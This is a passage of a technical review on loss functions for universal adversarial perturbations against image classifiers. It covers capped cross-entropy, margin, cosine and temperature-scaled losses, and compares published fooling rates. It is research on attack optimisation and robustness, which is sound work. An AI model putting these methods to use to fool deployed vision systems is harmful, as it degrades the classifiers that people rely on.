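With a high cap this does no harm, because all the images in the batch are fooled and the attacker loses only the time spent computing a useless gradient. With a low cap, some of the images may still be classified correctly, and only an update to δ from another batch can change that. This is more likely with small groups, and Mummadi and colleagues used groups of 5 to 64 images. In a group of one, the attack stops when the loss on that image reaches the cap.

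### What the cap leaves unrepaired

Capping the loss does not increase the gradient weight of a confidently correct image. If one image is fooled with a loss of 3 and another is correctly classified with a loss of 0.01, their gradient weights are 0.95 and 0.01, so the fooled image has 95 times the weight. A cap of 9 does not affect this imbalance until the fooled image's loss reaches 9. A cap of 1.61 removes the fooled image from the gradient immediately.

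Images still below the cap keep their unequal weights. An image near the decision boundary, with a weight of about 0.5, has 50 times the weight of an image with a loss of 0.01. This may be an advantage, since images near the boundary are often the easiest to fool, and an attacker with a limited budget has no reason to start with the hardest ones. But confidently classified images have little influence on the perturbation until most of the others have crossed the cap, which may never happen in some batches.

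Many similar images can also dominate an average even if none of them has a large loss. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021) faced this problem in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, where they attacked networks that find and label several objects in one photograph. They capped each object's loss, for the same reason as Shafahi and colleagues. A class with many objects in a photograph still contributed more to the total loss than a class with few, so they also divided each class's loss by the number of its objects. Similarly, if a universal perturbation were trained on ten times as many images of dogs as of cats, capping the loss would not correct the imbalance.

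### How high should the cap be?

A cap is safe, meaning that every image whose loss exceeds it is misclassified, if it is at least ln K, where K is the number of classes. Of the two published caps, one is above this threshold and the other is below it for the data on which their inventors used them.

| Cap | p at the cap | Data | ln K | Is every image above the cap misclassified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
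| 9 (Shafahi and colleagues) | 0.0001 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 6.91 | Yes |
| 1.61 (Mummadi and colleagues) | 0.2 | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 2.30 | No |
| 1.61 (Mummadi and colleagues) | 0.2 | ImageNet subset, 200 classes | 5.30 | No |

A cap of 9 is safe for up to 8,103 classes, but a cap of −ln 0.2, which equals ln 5, is safe only for up to five.

The low cap can therefore drop an image that the attack has not yet fooled. Suppose there are ten classes, and the correct class has a probability of 0.19 while the other nine have 0.09 each. The loss is 1.66, just above the cap, so the image stops contributing. The correct class is still about twice as probable as any other, but a few more steps might have fooled the image.

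An image can reach a cap of 1.61 without being fooled only if the network's output is unusually flat. If the correct class has a probability below 0.2 and still ranks first, at least five other classes must share the remaining probability. This rarely happens in a network that usually assigns most of the probability to one or two classes, so the cap works much like a test of whether the image is fooled. Images that are not fooled are more likely to reach the cap in networks that spread probability across many classes.

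Mummadi and colleagues explain their cap by saying that the attacker should have no incentive to push the correct class's probability below 0.2. This is exact only for one-hot labels, but they also used label smoothing, which gives every class a small share of the label, and computed the loss from the smoothed labels. Suppose the smoothed label gives 0.91 to the correct class and 0.01 to each of nine others. If the network assigns a probability of 0.25 to the correct class, 0.7492 to one rival and 0.0001 to each of the other eight, plain cross-entropy is 1.39, but the smoothed loss is 2.00. The loss is then above the cap even though the correct class still has a probability above 0.2. The extra loss comes from the eight classes with probabilities near zero.

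Releasing images too late is also a mistake. On CIFAR-10, an image is certainly fooled once its loss passes 2.30, but a cap of 9 keeps it in the gradient until its loss reaches 9, with a weight between 0.9 and 1. This reasoning favors the lowest safe cap, ln K, which is 2.30 for CIFAR-10's 10 classes.

A higher cap may still help, though, because the attacker computes δ on training images but wants it to fool unseen ones. If δ moves a training image only just across the boundary, a similar unseen image may stay on the correct side. Pushing training images somewhat past the boundary may therefore provide a useful safety margin, which a cap at the boundary would remove.

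One comparison by Shafahi and colleagues is consistent with this but can't prove it. They ran their gradient method and the DeepFool-based algorithm, which skips an image as soon as its label changes, on the same 5,000 ImageNet training images for ten passes. On the validation images, the DeepFool-based perturbations reduced Inception-V1's accuracy to 40.7%, and the gradient method's reduced it to 19.8%. For VGG16, the figures were 36.0% and 22.5%. The two methods also differ in how they choose each step and how many images they use at a time, so skipping images may have had little to do with the gap.

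Mummadi and colleagues did not cap the loss for targeted attacks. A targeted attack minimizes the cross-entropy to the target class, which cannot fall below zero, so the attacker can gain only a limited amount from any one image. The images furthest from the target have the largest losses, so a cap would remove them from the gradient before the attack had made any progress on them, and keep the images already close to the target.

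### Experiments on the cap

Shafahi and colleagues tested the effect of the cap by attacking Inception-V3 using PGD with different values of β and with no cap. Because results vary slightly with the random starting conditions, they repeated each setting with five random subsets of the training data. They then measured accuracy on the whole ImageNet validation set with the perturbation added. Inception-V3 classifies 78% of the clean validation images correctly.

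The attack was more successful with cross-entropy capped at 9 than with no cap. The paper plots the accuracies but gives no numbers for either setting, so the size of the effect is unclear. The paper's main attack on the same network lowered accuracy to 20.1%, but the text doesn't show how much of that drop depended on the cap.

The test also covers only one network, and it measures accuracy, which on ImageNet gives only wide bounds on the fooling rate. It uses only sign steps, which should favour the cap for the reason given above. Still, it changes the cap while keeping the network, data and optimiser the same, so it tests the argument directly.

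Nobody appears to have published a later test of this kind for universal perturbations on image classifiers. Mummadi and colleagues report no comparison with and without their cap. Their experiments do show that sharing perturbations during training helps. On CIFAR-10, the smallest universal perturbation that caused at least 75% errors grew from 14.9 for an undefended network to 44.1 after training with each perturbation shared across a group of 64 images, while clean accuracy fell from 93.25% to about 90%. At the same accuracy, ordinary adversarial training gave robustness about 5 lower on this measure. Their method used the cap throughout, so we can't tell from these figures whether it helped or hurt.

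Later work has mostly adopted the cap without testing it. Liu, Zhong and colleagues use a cap of 9 for both their own attack and the method of Shafahi and colleagues, and give the same reason, that one image's infinite loss could dominate the average. Their ablations, on VGG16, vary how the attack combines gradients, the batch size and the number of inner steps, but not the cap. Liu, Zhong and colleagues also compute the loss against the model's prediction for the clean image, which may be wrong, rather than the true label. Any image whose loss is above a safe cap has therefore changed its predicted label and counts towards the fooling rate.

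Chen and colleagues do test different caps, but in training object detectors, so their ablation shows how the cap affects the trained detector's robustness, not how many images a universal perturbation fools. *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) limits logits instead of the loss, in an attack meant to make a model misclassify images of one class as another while leaving its predictions for all other classes unchanged. The limit is mainly meant to keep the first goal from overwhelming the second. The paper mentions only as a secondary benefit that the limit can help stop single images from dominating the gradient.

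Only one experiment supports the claim that capping cross-entropy improves a universal attack, and the size of the effect is unknown. The mathematical argument for the cap is sound, and the experiment is consistent with it, but neither shows that leaving out the cap lowers the fooling rate by much.

### Why the cap hardly matters for a single image

For an attack on one image, a short proof settles the question. Let φ be any function with a positive derivative φ′, so that φ(L) rises whenever the loss L rises. By the chain rule,

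∇φ(L) = φ′(L) · ∇L

The factor φ′(L) is one positive number that multiplies the gradient at every pixel. It can't turn a positive entry into a negative one, so

sign(∇φ(L)) = sign(∇L)

If PGD runs twice from the same starting point, once with L and once with φ(L), the first steps are identical, so both runs reach the same point. The same is true of every later step, so both runs end with the same perturbation and the same predicted label.

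This holds even if φ turns an unbounded loss into a bounded one. For example, φ(L) = 1 − e^(−L) equals 1 − p and never exceeds 1. Its derivative is e^(−L), so at a loss of 10 the new gradient is about 22,000 times smaller than the old one. PGD still takes the same step with either loss, unless the computer rounds the smaller gradient to zero.

The cap differs slightly because min(L, β) stops rising at β. While the loss is below β, the derivative is 1 and the capped and plain runs coincide. Once the loss passes β, the capped run stops and the plain run continues. If β is at least ln K, the image is already misclassified by then and stays misclassified in the capped run. The cap therefore can't turn a success into a failure, and it could help only in the unusual case where the plain run later returns to a correct prediction. If β is below ln K, the capped run may stop before the image is misclassified.

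When several images share the perturbation, the factor φ′ is different for each of them:

∇ Σ_i φ(L_i) = Σ_i φ′(L_i) · ∇L_i

Suppose two images have cross-entropy gradients of +0.3 and −0.5 at one pixel, and their correct classes have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. With plain cross-entropy, the gradients sum to −0.2, so the attack darkens the pixel. The loss 1 − p multiplies each gradient by p, the probability of the correct class. The gradients become +0.15 and −0.05, which sum to +0.10, so the attack brightens the pixel. The two losses rank perturbations of any single image in the same order, but they change this pixel of the shared perturbation in opposite directions.

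Replacing the loss with an increasing function of itself can reverse a PGD step only at pixels where the images' gradients differ in sign. If all the gradients at a pixel have the same sign, multiplying them by positive factors can't change the sign of their sum. A cap sets some factors to zero, which can't reverse the sign either, though the pixel stops changing if every image is above the cap. The replacement also has no effect on the step if it multiplies every image's gradient by the same positive factor, as when an attacker divides the sum by the number of images or uses logarithms to base 2.

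The attack by Liu, Zhong and colleagues uses both single-image and summed gradients. For AlexNet, each inner step uses the sign of one image's gradient, so the cap can only cancel that step. The attack then sums the gradients from many inner steps and uses the sign of the total for the main update, whose direction the cap can change.

Even for one image, capping can affect optimisers that depend on the size of the gradient. With plain gradient ascent, a smaller φ′ means a shorter step. Momentum adds up gradients from successive steps, so φ′ changes how much each one counts. Adam largely cancels a constant factor, but not one that changes as the loss rises.

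The proof also requires that the new loss depend only on the old one. With two classes, a margin loss meets this requirement because cross-entropy equals ln(1 + e^g), where g is the wrong logit minus the correct logit. Cross-entropy therefore increases with g, and the two losses give the same PGD steps. With three or more classes, two outputs can have the same cross-entropy but different gaps between the correct logit and the largest wrong logit. Switching to a margin loss can then change the direction of the step even for a single image, which capping cross-entropy never does.

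## Which other losses stop rewarding images that are already fooled?

Capping cross-entropy sets an image's gradient weight to zero once its loss is high enough. Other functions of the same probability p change the weight gradually, and some reduce it for fooled images without a threshold. These functions don't change which wrong class an image moves towards. Losses built on logits can change both the weight and the wrong class, so when one of them beats cross-entropy, either change could be the reason.

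### Functions of the correct class's probability

The gradient of cross-entropy is (1 − p) · D, where D is the average direction over the wrong classes, Σ q_i (∇z_i − ∇z_y). Because p = e^(−L), the chain rule gives ∇p = −p(1 − p) · D. An attacker who raises some function f(p) therefore follows

∇f(p) = −f′(p) · p(1 − p) · D

The factor in front of D is the gradient weight. For the usual choices of f it works out as follows:

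- Plain cross-entropy, −ln p, has f′ = −1/p, so the weight is 1 − p.
- Capped cross-entropy has the same weight below the cap and zero above it.
- The probability loss, 1 − p, has f′ = −1, so the weight is p(1 − p).
- The function ln(1 − p) has f′ = −1/(1 − p), so the weight is p.
- The logarithm of cross-entropy, ln(−ln p), has f′ = −1/(p · (−ln p)), so the weight is (1 − p)/(−ln p).

| Quantity the attacker raises | Upper limit | Weight at p = 0.999 | at p = 0.5 | at p = 0.001 |
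|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln p | none | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| −ln p, capped at 9 | 9 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| −ln p, capped at 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 − p | 1 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| ln(1 − p) | 0 | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| ln(−ln p) | none | 0.9995 | 0.72 | 0.14 |

Only the ratios within a row affect PGD. Plain cross-entropy gives the fooled image in the last column 999 times the weight of the confidently correct one. Capping the loss at 9 doesn't change this, because the loss at p = 0.001 is only 6.9.

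The probability loss gives images near p = 0.5 about 250 times the weight of images at either end. Its average over a set of images is the share of errors expected if the model drew each answer at random according to its probabilities, so it is a fairly close smooth approximation to the error count. In the earlier example with four images, perturbation A (losses of 40, 0, 0 and 0) scores 0.25 and perturbation B (5, 5, 5 and 0) scores 0.74. If B's three high losses were only 2.5, B would still score higher than A, at 0.69, whereas a cap of 9 would rank A higher. But a perturbation that gives all four images a loss of 1.5, and may fool none of them, scores 0.78, which is higher than both. The probability loss also gives confidently correct images as little weight as cross-entropy does.

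*NAG* (2017), which trains a network to generate universal perturbations, goes furthest in the other direction. According to Weng and colleagues, its fooling loss is −ln(1 − p), which the attacker lowers. Here p is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the clean image, so the loss matches the fooling rate and needs no correct labels. The weight is p itself. An image loses its influence as the attack on it succeeds, and confidently classified images have the most. (The full attack adds a second term that rewards varied perturbations, which the table leaves out.)

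Using ln(1 − p) reverses the problem with cross-entropy. It has an upper limit but no lower one, so a single image that the perturbation cannot fool can pull the average down without limit. Some images do resist different perturbations. Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, computed five universal perturbations for one VGG16 network. Each failed to change the labels of 1,282 to 1,438 of 50,000 validation images, and any two failed on at least 1,028 of the same images. Suppose 3% of images stay near p = 1 while p falls to 0.001 on the rest. Since each image's weight is p, the 3% together get about 30 times the weight of all the other images, although the attack may never fool them. Fooled images do regain weight if an update starts to raise their p again.

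### The logarithm of cross-entropy

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, also train a generator network, which turns a fixed random pattern into a universal perturbation. They minimise −ln(−ln p), the negative logarithm of cross-entropy, citing good experimental results. Weng and colleagues list this loss without the outer logarithm, so the "negative CE" they tested is plain cross-entropy.

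The logarithm gives a confidently correct image nearly full weight and shrinks a fooled image's weight roughly in proportion to 1/L. A confidently correct image has about seven times the weight of a fooled image with p = 0.001, and an image with L = 40 has a weight of only 0.025. The logarithmic loss still has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that raising L from 5 to 40 adds only 2.1.

For targeted attacks, Poursaeed and colleagues minimise the logarithm of the cross-entropy to the target class. This loss has no lower limit, because the cross-entropy can come arbitrarily close to zero. As the target's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.999, an image's weight rises from 0.14 to almost 1, whereas with plain targeted cross-entropy it falls towards zero. Images that already count as successes therefore get seven times the weight of images far from the target. Although taking the logarithm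 helps an attacker in the untargeted case, in the targeted case it brings back the problem that a bounded loss avoids.

Both results assume that the logarithm applies to each image separately, as in the paper's formula. Averaging cross-entropy over a batch before taking the logarithm divides every image's gradient by the same number, so PGD would take the same steps as with plain cross-entropy.

### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

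All the losses so far share the direction D, an average over the wrong classes. The margin loss replaces it with the direction that closes the gap to a single rival. It comes from Carlini and Wagner, who were looking for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen class t. Instead of fixing a budget, they minimised

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where f should be zero or less when the model predicts t, and the constant c sets the balance between the two terms. They tried seven versions of f on 1,000 random MNIST cases. For each case they searched for the best c in 20 rounds and ran 10,000 steps of the Adam optimiser per round.

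In the table, r is the strongest class other than t, and softplus(u) means ln(1 + e^u), a smooth version of max(u, 0). The average case uses a random target class, and the worst case uses the hardest one. Distortion is the Euclidean size of the perturbation, averaged over successful attacks only, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The figures are for the version of the attack that uses a change of variables to keep pixels valid.

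| Objective f | Mean distortion, average case | Success, average case | Success, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ = 1 − cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% | 100% |
| f₂ = max(p_r − p_t, 0) | 3.22 | 44% | 18% |
| f₃ = softplus(p_r − p_t) − ln 2 | 3.47 | 44% | 17% |
| f₄ = max(0.5 − p_t, 0) | 4.03 | 55% | 24% |
| f₅ = −ln(2p_t − 2) | 3.58 | 100% | 100% |
| f₆ = max(z_r − z_t, 0) | 3.47 | 100% | 100% |
| f₇ = softplus(z_r − z_t) − ln 2 | 3.53 | 100% | 100% |

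Carlini and Wagner chose f₆, the margin between logits, because it always succeeded and needed the least distortion. They attribute the differences between losses to the constant c, which weights the loss against the size of the perturbation. Along a straight line from a clean image to its adversarial version, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so the gradient of f₆ stays roughly constant and one value of c suits the whole search. The target's probability, which f₄ uses, follows an S-shaped curve. Its gradient is tiny near the clean image, so the attack needs a huge c (about a million on average) to change the image at all. Once the image has changed a little, the gradient grows exponentially, and with the same c the size of the perturbation no longer affects the search.

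This explanation fits the losses on probabilities well, since f₄ has a weight of p_t(1 − p_t), but it fits cross-entropy badly. Carlini and Wagner report that cross-entropy performed worst, and that its average gradient grew from about 2⁻²⁰ at the clean image to 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. Targeted cross-entropy has a weight of 1 − p_t, which is close to 1 at the clean image and falls as p_t rises. The measured pattern looks more like the cross-entropy of the correct class, whose weight starts near zero.

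The comparison is strong evidence against the three losses built on probability differences or on 0.5 − p_t, which failed on about half the average cases, but weak evidence against targeted cross-entropy. f₁ never failed, although it needed 25% more distortion than f₆. However, minimising f₁ as printed would push an image away from its target, and f₅ as printed is undefined, because 2p_t − 2 is never positive. If the intended f₅ was −ln(2p_t), it differs from targeted cross-entropy only by the constant ln 2, and it came within about 3% of the best distortion. With two classes, f₇ is also exactly targeted cross-entropy minus ln 2.

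### The floor of the margin loss

In their final attack, Carlini and Wagner replaced the zero in f₆ with an adjustable floor:

max(z_r − z_t, −κ)

The attack lowers this value until the target's logit leads by κ, and then the gradient is zero. They set κ to 0 and kept larger values for when the attack needs a confident wrong answer. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that, for a single image, only the distance term is left once the model predicts the target, so the attack can concentrate on shrinking the perturbation.

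With a universal perturbation there is no distance to shrink within a fixed budget, and the floor does a different job. It releases an image so that the others determine the next update. The untargeted version, in which y is the correct class and r the strongest wrong one, is

max(z_y − z_r, −κ)

Each image has a weight of 1 until a wrong class leads the correct one by κ, and a weight of 0 after that. A correctly classified image at p = 0.999 therefore counts as much as one at the decision boundary, unlike with capped cross-entropy. With κ = 0, an image stops counting exactly when its label changes, whatever the number of classes, so the attacker doesn't need a safety threshold such as ln K.

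When one wrong class dominates, cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^g), where g is that class's lead over the true class, so a floor of κ stops rewarding an image at the same point as a cap of ln(1 + e^κ). A cap of 9 corresponds to κ of about 9, a cap of 1.61 to κ of about 1.39, and a cap of ln 2 to κ = 0. Raising κ therefore involves the same trade-off as raising the cap.

Weng and colleagues also list the loss that Hayes and Danezis used in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017), which takes the difference between log-probabilities instead of logits. The two losses are the same because ln p_i is z_i minus a term common to all classes, which cancels in the difference. Hayes and Danezis add a penalty on the size of the perturbation.

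The floor limits how much a fooled image can lower the average loss, but an image that is still classified correctly can raise it without limit. In the earlier example, one perturbation moved 99 of 100 images just past the boundary and left the last one correct by a margin of 100, while another left all 100 correct by 0.001. With κ = 0, the average losses are 1 and 0.001, so an attacker who minimizes the average still picks the second perturbation, even though it fools no images.

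### Blocking the gradient through other classes

The margin loss does two things to a targeted attack at once: it raises the target's logit and lowers the strongest rival's. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, argue that the second is a waste for a universal perturbation, and they compare two clamped losses. The first is the margin loss with its floor. The second has the same value, but the attacker treats z_r as a fixed number when computing the gradient:

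- first clamped loss: gradient ∇z_r − ∇z_t until the target leads by κ, then zero
- second clamped loss: gradient −∇z_t until the target leads by κ, then zero

Both are gradients of a loss that the attacker minimizes. In the second version, the rival's logit still determines when an image stops contributing to the gradient, but it no longer affects the gradient's direction.

Their reason comes from comparing the logits a VGG19 network produces for a clean image, a targeted universal perturbation alone, and the sum of the two. The logits for the sum correlated strongly with those for the perturbation and hardly at all with those for the image. They conclude that the perturbation carries features of the target class, while the image acts as noise. On that view, an attacker should use the whole perturbation budget to strengthen the target's features. Lowering the logits of rival classes would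 mean working against a different class for nearly every image.

The same paper rejects cross-entropy for a similar reason, namely that its gradient involves the logits of all classes. The paper's simplest alternative raises the target's logit, with no floor on the loss. This loss and the second clamped loss have the same direction for each image, so comparing them isolates the effect of no longer rewarding images that are already fooled. The clamped version had the higher targeted fooling rate on four of five networks. Blocking the rival's gradient has less support, since it raised the targeted fooling rate above that of the first clamped loss on only two of the five.

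For untargeted attacks, they keep the gradient through the strongest wrong class so that the search can find a dominant class by itself. When the same wrong class is strongest for many images, all of those images contribute to raising its logit, which probably makes it the strongest wrong class for still more images. Without this term, the attack would only lower each image's correct logit, and the correct class differs from image to image.

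### When one perturbation must also spare some images

The conflict between images is sharper in a class-discriminative attack, where one perturbation should fool a model on chosen classes and leave its accuracy on all others intact. *CD-UAP* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020), from the same group, therefore uses one loss for images from the attacked classes and another for images from the protected classes, and draws half of each batch from each set.

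For the attacked classes, one candidate was the logit z_c of the class that the model predicts for the clean image, which the attacker lowers. This loss has no limit. They expected lowering a logit to be easier than raising one, so the attack on the chosen classes would overwhelm the protection of the rest. Their remedy was the bounded logit loss

max(z_c − max_(i≠c) z_i, 0)

which is the untargeted margin loss with κ = 0, measured from the model's own clean prediction. It is zero once the label has changed, and from then on only the protected images and the attacked images not yet fooled shape the update.

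They tested three losses for five attacked classes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and combined them with different losses for the protected classes. They settled on cross-entropy for the protected classes because it did slightly better there than the bounded logit loss. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the combinations with cross-entropy. A good attack has a large first number and a small second one.

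| Loss for attacked classes | CIFAR-10: attacked / protected | CIFAR-100: attacked / protected |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.4 / 48.5 | 60.4 / 50.5 |
| Plain logit | 85.7 / 24.1 | 63.4 / 47.1 |
| Bounded logit | 81.9 / 10.2 | 48.8 / 17.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the bounded loss did about 4 points worse than the plain logit loss on the attacked classes and 14 points better on the protected ones. On CIFAR-100, it did 15 points worse and 30 points better. This is good evidence that continuing to push images that are already fooled worsens results on other images. The design makes this effect unusually large, because the attack has to change the labels of one group of images and preserve those of the other, whereas an ordinary universal attack tries to change them all. The bounded loss also raises the logit of the strongest rival class, which the plain logit loss does not, so the floor may not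 explain the whole difference.

### Four losses that change the wrong class

The remaining losses differ from cross-entropy mainly in which class they push an image toward. Below, l is the class to which the model gives the lowest probability on the clean image, c is the class it predicts for that image, and T is a positive number called the temperature.

| Loss | What the attacker does | Limit in that direction |
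|---|---|---|
| Least-likely-class cross-entropy | lowers −ln p_l | 0 |
| Relative cross-entropy | raises −ln softmax(z(x + δ) − z(x))_c | none |
| Cosine loss | lowers z(x) · z(x + δ) / (‖z(x)‖ ‖z(x + δ)‖) | −1 |
| Scaled cross-entropy | raises −ln softmax(z/T)_y | none |

**Least-likely-class cross-entropy** turns an untargeted attack into a targeted one with a different target for each image. It is bounded, but it keeps rewarding changes to images that are already fooled. Suppose an attack has moved a cat photograph to "dog" with a probability of 0.98, while its least likely class has a probability of 0.001. The image already counts towards the fooling rate, but its weight is still 0.999. Poursaeed and colleagues used this loss, inside a logarithm, as an alternative to their main one and found the two competitive. Weng and colleagues describe it as a push towards the furthest decision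 boundary, which they blame for the lower fooling rates they measured with it. Universal perturbations add another difficulty, because images with different least likely classes pull the same perturbation towards different targets.

**Relative cross-entropy** applies the softmax to the change in each logit, not the logit itself. Before the attack starts, every change is zero, so each of K classes gets a share of 1/K. With 1,000 classes, every image therefore starts with a weight of 0.999, however confident the model was. The weight moves closer to 1 as the attack succeeds. This loss therefore avoids neglecting confidently correct images, but it keeps rewarding images that are already fooled.

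Relative cross-entropy pushes hardest towards the wrong class whose logit has risen the most, which may not be the class with the nearest boundary. Suppose the cat photograph has clean logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for fox, and a perturbation changes them to 4, 3.5 and 2. Plain cross-entropy directs 82% of its push towards dog, which is only 0.5 behind cat. Relative cross-entropy directs 82% towards fox, which has risen the most. The formula therefore doesn't support Weng and colleagues' grouping of relative cross-entropy with plain cross-entropy as a push towards the nearest boundary.

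Weng and colleagues' loss has no upper limit when it is computed from logits. Elsewhere they use the same symbol for probabilities, and with those the loss could not exceed about 7.9 for 1,000 classes. Their targeted version adds the cross-entropy of the clean image to plain targeted cross-entropy. The added term does not depend on the perturbation, so its gradient is zero and the attack is the same as with plain targeted cross-entropy.

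**The cosine loss** measures the angle between the logits of the clean and the perturbed image. Zhang, Benz and colleagues introduced it in the paper that also counted the stubborn images, mainly because it needs no labels. If θ is the angle, the gradient with respect to the perturbed logits has length sin θ / ‖z(x + δ)‖. For logits of a given length, an image has the most influence when the angle is 90 degrees, and none when the two sets of logits point in the same or in opposite directions. Their algorithm starts from δ = 0, where the angle and the exact gradient are both zero, so it needs rounding errors, which Adam enlarges, or a small random start to get moving.

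The cosine loss is not directly tied to the label. If the cat photograph's logits change from (4, 3, 0) to (3.5, 3.6, 0), the label becomes "dog" but the cosine is still 0.99. If they change to (4, −3, 0), the label stays "cat" but the cosine drops to 0.28. The second change scores far better because the loss treats all high clean logits alike. When the clean and current logits are at 90 degrees, the loss lowers each logit in proportion to its clean value, so the dog logit falls three quarters as fast as the cat logit, whereas a margin loss would raise the dog logit. The cosine loss therefore tends to move images away from similar classes as well as from the correct one.

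Even so, Zhang and colleagues found that a perturbation made with this loss on VGG16 sent 90.1% of images to "brain coral", a class they had not chosen as a target. They also tried to encourage a single dominant class directly, by raising the cosine similarity between the logits of the perturbation alone and those of the perturbed image. This worked less well than the original loss, as did combining the two.

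**Scaled cross-entropy** divides all logits by T before the softmax. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) shows that its gradient with respect to the logits is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient, computed with the scaled probabilities and divided by T. The weight is therefore (1 − p_T)/T, where p_T is the scaled probability of the correct class. For the earlier pair of images with logits of (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0), raising T from 1 to 10 reduces the ratio of the fooled image's weight to the other's from about 11,000 to 1.9. Scaling can also make an attack work on a single image. Croce and Hein describe a CIFAR-10 network on which PGD was ineffective, because nearly all gradient entries had vanished, until they divided the logits by a constant.

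A high temperature T also spreads the gradient evenly over all wrong classes. For targeted attacks, *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) shows that with 1,000 classes and a large T, the contributions of the other classes nearly cancel. This leaves 1/T times the gradient of the plain logit loss, so sign steps go in almost the same direction with either loss.

A low temperature instead concentrates the push on the strongest wrong class, as the margin loss does, but it also drives the weight of every correctly classified image to zero while fooled images keep theirs. An attacker who changes only the temperature of an untargeted attack therefore has to choose between balancing the weights across images and focusing the push on one wrong class.

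## How much does the loss change the fooling rate of universal perturbations?

The gradient weight of a loss shows which images will influence a shared perturbation, but measuring how many of them the perturbation fools requires experiments. In the main controlled comparison, Weng and colleagues tested six untargeted losses with two attack methods and kept everything else the same.

### Six untargeted losses under one set-up

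Each attack made five passes over 20,000 training images in batches of 20, using the Adam optimiser and an l-infinity limit of 10. The targets were three ImageNet networks (VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50), and the fooling rates come from the ImageNet validation set. Weng and colleagues also repeated the attacks with training images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, because a real attacker may not have the network's own training data.

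The comparison covers six losses: plain cross-entropy, relative cross-entropy, least-likely-class cross-entropy, the cosine loss, the margin loss and the feature loss. The feature loss raises the activations in the network's hidden layers without using the network's output. The comparison doesn't include capped cross-entropy, so it can't show whether a cap helps.

One of the two methods directly optimises a single fixed perturbation for all images. The other trains a generator network that takes a clean image and returns a perturbation for that image. Weng and colleagues call this second method universal because one trained generator serves every image, although the perturbation differs from image to image. Training the generator still involves trade-offs between images because they share its parameters, but they no longer have to share one perturbation.

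The table gives fooling rates averaged over the three networks.

| Loss | Direct, ImageNet | Direct, COCO | Generator, ImageNet | Generator, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 96.1% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| Cross-entropy | 94.2% | 93.3% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Relative cross-entropy | 94.2% | 94.0% | 98.5% | 95.9% |
| Feature loss | 90.0% | 90.0% | 92.2% | 93.4% |
| Margin | 88.3% | 77.5% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
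| Least-likely-class cross-entropy | 87.9% | 85.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

With direct optimisation on ImageNet, the fooling rates of the best and worst losses are 8 points apart. The ranking depends on the method. The cosine loss ranks first with direct optimisation but third or fourth with a generator, where plain cross-entropy ranks first. On COCO, the margin loss moves from last place to second.

Least-likely-class cross-entropy does badly throughout, even with the generator, which can give each image its own perturbation. Competition between images with different target classes is therefore probably not the main reason. Weng and colleagues' explanation, that the target class is too distant, fits both methods.

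In their untargeted attacks, plain cross-entropy beat the margin loss in all twelve combinations of network, method and training data. This contradicts their claim that margin losses consistently achieve a higher success rate in both targeted and untargeted attacks. The cosine loss had the highest fooling rate only under direct optimisation, not under both methods as they claim.

Differences in fooling rate look small when the rates are this close to 100%. With the generator on ImageNet, cross-entropy failed on 1.0% of images and the margin loss on 2.1%. The gap is only about one percentage point, but the margin loss failed on about twice as many images.

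### The disputed result for the margin loss

Weng and colleagues found the margin loss 6 points worse than cross-entropy on a fixed perturbation. It should have done better if the argument about competing images holds, because it stops rewarding fooled images. Zhang, Benz and colleagues did find it better than cross-entropy when they used their class-discriminative method to attack all ImageNet classes at once, also with a limit of 10. They used the margin loss with its floor at zero, which they call the bounded logit loss.

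| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin, floor at zero |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 93.5% | 94.2% |
| ResNet152 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| Inception-V3 | 83.1% | 85.9% |

Both comparisons include VGG19. Their fooling rates with cross-entropy are close (94.7% and 93.5%), but with the margin loss Weng and colleagues report 88.7% and Zhang, Benz and colleagues 94.2%. In their work on the mutual influence of images and perturbations, Zhang, Benz and colleagues reached 95.0% on VGG19 and 94.3% on VGG16 with an untargeted margin loss, again about 6 points above Weng's figures. The fooling rate for the same loss and network can therefore differ as much between implementations as it does between cross-entropy and the margin loss in Weng's experiment.

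It isn't clear why the margin loss did poorly in Weng's experiment. The learning rate is an obvious possible cause, since each method used the same rate for all six losses, which might need different ones. But for direct optimisation, Weng and colleagues took their rate of 0.005 from the mutual-influence paper, which used margin losses, so it should have suited the margin loss if it suited any of the six.

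With direct optimisation, switching the training images from ImageNet to COCO lowered the margin loss's fooling rate by 10.8 points, while none of the other five losses fell by more than 2.5. Weng and colleagues conclude that the choice of training data makes no significant difference, which fits the other five losses but not the margin loss. A loss that stops pushing an image soon after it crosses the decision boundary could produce such a drop, because a perturbation that only just works on COCO images may fail on ImageNet. This can't be the full explanation, because Zhang, Benz and colleagues used a loss that stops exactly at the boundary and still reached 94.2%.

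### Transfer to other networks

A universal perturbation often works on networks other than the source model. Weng and colleagues computed perturbations on ResNet-50 and VGG-19 and added them to images for four other networks: DenseNet-121, GoogLeNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-16. These are the average fooling rates with ImageNet training images:

| Loss | Direct, from ResNet-50 | Direct, from VGG-19 | Generator, from ResNet-50 | Generator, from VGG-19 |
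|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 71.3% | 64.1% | 73.3% | 56.8% |
| Relative cross-entropy | 61.5% | 50.7% | 74.1% | 60.1% |
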